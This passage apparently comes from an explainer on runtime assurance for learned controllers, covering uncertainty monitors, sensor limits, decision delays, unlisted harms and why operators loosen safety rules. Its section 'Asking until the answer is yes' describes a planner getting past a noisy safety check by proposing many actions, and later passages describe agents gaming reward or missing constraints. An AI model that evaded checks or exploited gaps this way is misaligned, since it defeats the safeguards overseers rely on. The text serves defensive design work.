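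An *uncertainty monitor* compares the machine's actual motion with the motion that $Ax + Bu$ predicts. Wang and colleagues prove that its output is a smoothed version of the unknown term. This holds whatever commands the task controller sends, so faulty commands can't hide the damage. The fallback takes over if the monitor's estimate exceeds a threshold, or if the state is about to leave the safe region.

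Smoothing removes noise but delays the alarm. Suppose a car's brakes should slow it by 5 m/s² but an unmapped slope reduces this to 4 m/s², leaving 1 m/s² unexplained. If the monitor smooths over half a second and its threshold is 0.5 m/s², the alarm comes after about 0.35 seconds. A car at 15 m/s travels roughly 5 m in that time.

The fallback in RSimplex also compensates for the damage. Wang and colleagues prove that it keeps the machine within a known distance of the path that an ideal, undamaged model would follow. Designers can therefore calculate the safe region from the ideal model and shrink it by that distance.

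RSimplex's guarantee requires designers to know in advance how large the unknown term can become and how quickly it can vary with the state, so they must set limits on damage they may never have seen. It also requires a minimum time between failures, and no sensor or actuator may fail. The guarantee can therefore cover a damaged wheel, but not a drifting thermometer or a broken brake.

### Two states that look the same

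Even sensors that work perfectly may not detect everything that matters. For example, a car's camera might barely be able to tell a wet road from black ice. The switching rule should let the car hold its speed on the wet road, where that is safe, but not on the ice, where it is dangerous.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on how well any rule can do this. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the highest acceptable chance of approving the action on ice, and $\beta$ the chance of rejecting it on the wet road. Let $\delta$ measure how different the two roads look to the sensors: no event in the readings is more than $\delta$ likelier on one road than on the other. The chance of approval can't differ by more than $\delta$ either, so

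$$(1-\beta) - \bar\alpha \le \delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

If the two roads look identical, $\delta$ is zero, and a rule that approves the action on ice at most 1% of the time must reject it on the wet road at least 99% of the time. Even with $\delta = 0.6$, the rule must reject at least 39% of safe proposals. These limits hold however good the fallback or the test is.

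More information can help if it separates the two cases. A light touch on the brakes, for example, might reveal how slippery the road is, which would increase $\delta$. If no possible test can distinguish the states, further observations will not help.

#### Asking until the answer is yes

Uncertainty also gives a task policy a way past the rule without any intention to cheat. Suppose a noisy check wrongly approves 5% of dangerous actions. A planner proposes ten dangerous actions in turn and carries out the first that passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

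$$1 - (1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

With 50 attempts it is 92%. The rate of 5% is correct for a single action, but the system doesn't choose its actions singly.

The cooling agent searches in a similar way. It generates up to 100,000 candidates, filters them with learned predictions and usually picks the one that should use the least energy. If the filter wrongly passed one candidate in 1,000, up to 100 unsafe candidates would remain. Cooling less is an easy way to save energy, so the search might favour those candidates. The extra margin applied where the ten networks disagree reduces this risk, but it doesn't help where they all make the same mistake.

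Wan and colleagues' solution is to approve a whole set of actions before the planner chooses, and to limit the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. The planner can then search the set without restriction, because every action in it has the same protection. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a limit on unsafe approvals that holds for every planner. The proof assumes that the planner has no other way to control the motors and that designers have certified the fallback separately.

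Such a set may be empty if the sensors provide too little information, in which case the fallback acts. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that perception software report "unknown" when its observations are missing or too uncertain. The switching rule can then hand control to the fallback, whereas a confident wrong guess would keep the task policy in control.

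### A decision that comes too late

Checks take time, and the machine keeps moving while they run. The cooling agent must decide within one minute of receiving its measurements. Even with four values for each continuous setting, its 12 settings have about ten million combinations. Luo and colleagues removed each setting's forbidden values before combining the rest with the next setting, which left at most 100,000 candidates to score.

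A minute would be far too long for an aircraft. In the student's case, a delay of one second would have used more than a quarter of the time left before impact.

Wang and colleagues treat late commands from the task controller as a software fault for the fallback to handle, but they assume that the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback have no such faults. This is a strong assumption if all the programs share a computer, since a task policy that takes up the processor may also delay the check on it. This is most likely in complicated situations, such as Mehmood and colleagues' 15 aircraft.

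In the hotel system, each building has one small computer, which other programs also use. The agent trains at two in the morning at reduced priority, so training shouldn't delay the decisions it makes every five minutes. An earlier version took 112 seconds to restart with 104 units, while Ali and colleagues' newer design takes a few seconds.

Bastani's rule of counting an unfinished check as a failed one works only if something detects that time has run out. A timer on separate hardware could do this, but it would also have to start the fallback without waiting for the overloaded computer. Zheng and colleagues recommend including limits on delay in each component's stated assumptions, along with the required sensor quality.

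### Harm that nobody listed

A guarantee that a system will avoid the unsafe set covers only the states that someone put in that set. Auto GCAS protects against hitting the ground, so even a perfect version would not prevent the quarter of F-16 fatalities that have other causes.

The cooling agent had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but had never needed to write down every rule in advance. Some rules were complicated, such as one that compared a temperature with a nested formula containing six other quantities, some of which the managers could change.

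A missing constraint matters more with a learned agent than with the old rules, because the agent searches for ways to save energy. For example, starting and stopping a chiller too often wears it out, so the constraints allowed a chiller to switch on and off at most once every two hours. Without that rule, an agent might have learned to save electricity by switching chillers frequently, which could have worn them out even while every temperature stayed within its limits.

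Ali and colleagues removed a similar incentive from the hotel agent's reward, a bonus for using less energy than the target. The bonus would have rewarded the agent for closing the valve even when that made the rooms uncomfortable.

The manual off switch gives some protection against harms that no constraint covers. A manager who sees a chiller switching on and off every few minutes can return control to the old rules. This works for a plant that changes slowly and has people watching it. In a car or an aircraft, the harm may happen before anyone recognises it.

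### Why people loosen the rule

Designers could protect against many of these failures by making the fallback intervene earlier. For example, a car that approaches a wall at 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² should start braking 22.5 m away.

| Problem | Extra distance needed | Speed at the wall without it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor reads 3 m too far | 3.0 m | 5.5 m/s |
| Slope reduces braking to 4 m/s² | 5.6 m | 6.7 m/s |
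| Decision comes 0.4 seconds late | 6.0 m | 7.7 m/s |
| All three together | 14.6 m | 10.8 m/s |

A car that allows for all three has to brake 37.1 m from the wall. On most days the sensor is accurate, the road is flat and the computer is on time, so the driver sees the car brake nearly 15 m too early for no apparent reason.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 received six different warning systems before Auto GCAS, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. The warnings often came too early, so pilots ignored them or even switched them off, and no warning could help an unconscious pilot.

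This experience explains why *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Suppose one system would prevent 99% of crashes, but 30% of pilots switch it off because it interferes. It prevents about 69% overall. A system that acts later and prevents only 90% does better if everyone leaves it on.

Acting late leaves less room for the errors in the table, so the predictions have to be accurate. Edwards Air Force Base reports that engineers adjusted the predicted flight paths, the automatic recoveries and the altitude buffers to protect against more crashes and reduce nuisance activations. Better predictions can do both, whereas changing the buffer alone improves one and worsens the other. According to Defence Blog, pilots can also override the system, so they can stop a needless recovery without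 switching the system off for the whole flight.

In a cooling plant, an unnecessary hand-over to the fallback wastes electricity. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the old rules used roughly 10 to 15% more energy than the agent. Overly strict constraints also reduce savings while the agent is in control. Gamble and Gao accepted smaller savings at first by restricting their system to a narrow range of conditions, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

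Luo and colleagues relaxed several constraints during their experiments, either because the rules left the agent with no permitted action or because they blocked actions that the agent would otherwise have chosen and the old controller had taken before. They agreed each change with Trane, which supplied the building controls. The old controller's record is reasonable evidence that an action is acceptable, but only in the situations where that controller took it. The agent might take the same action more often, or combine it with settings that the old controller never chose.

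A narrower filter also replaced the broad biology filter on Claude Fable 5 after many false alarms. In each of these systems, people can easily see the disruption an intervention causes but not the accident it may have prevented. A pilot who was about to pull up anyway and one who was about to crash experience the same sudden climb. If operators judge the rule by their impressions, they will probably count some necessary interventions as needless and loosen the rule too far. A fairer test is to record the state at each intervention and simulate what would have happened without the fallback, although the simulation will miss the danger if it relies on the same faulty sensor or outdated model.
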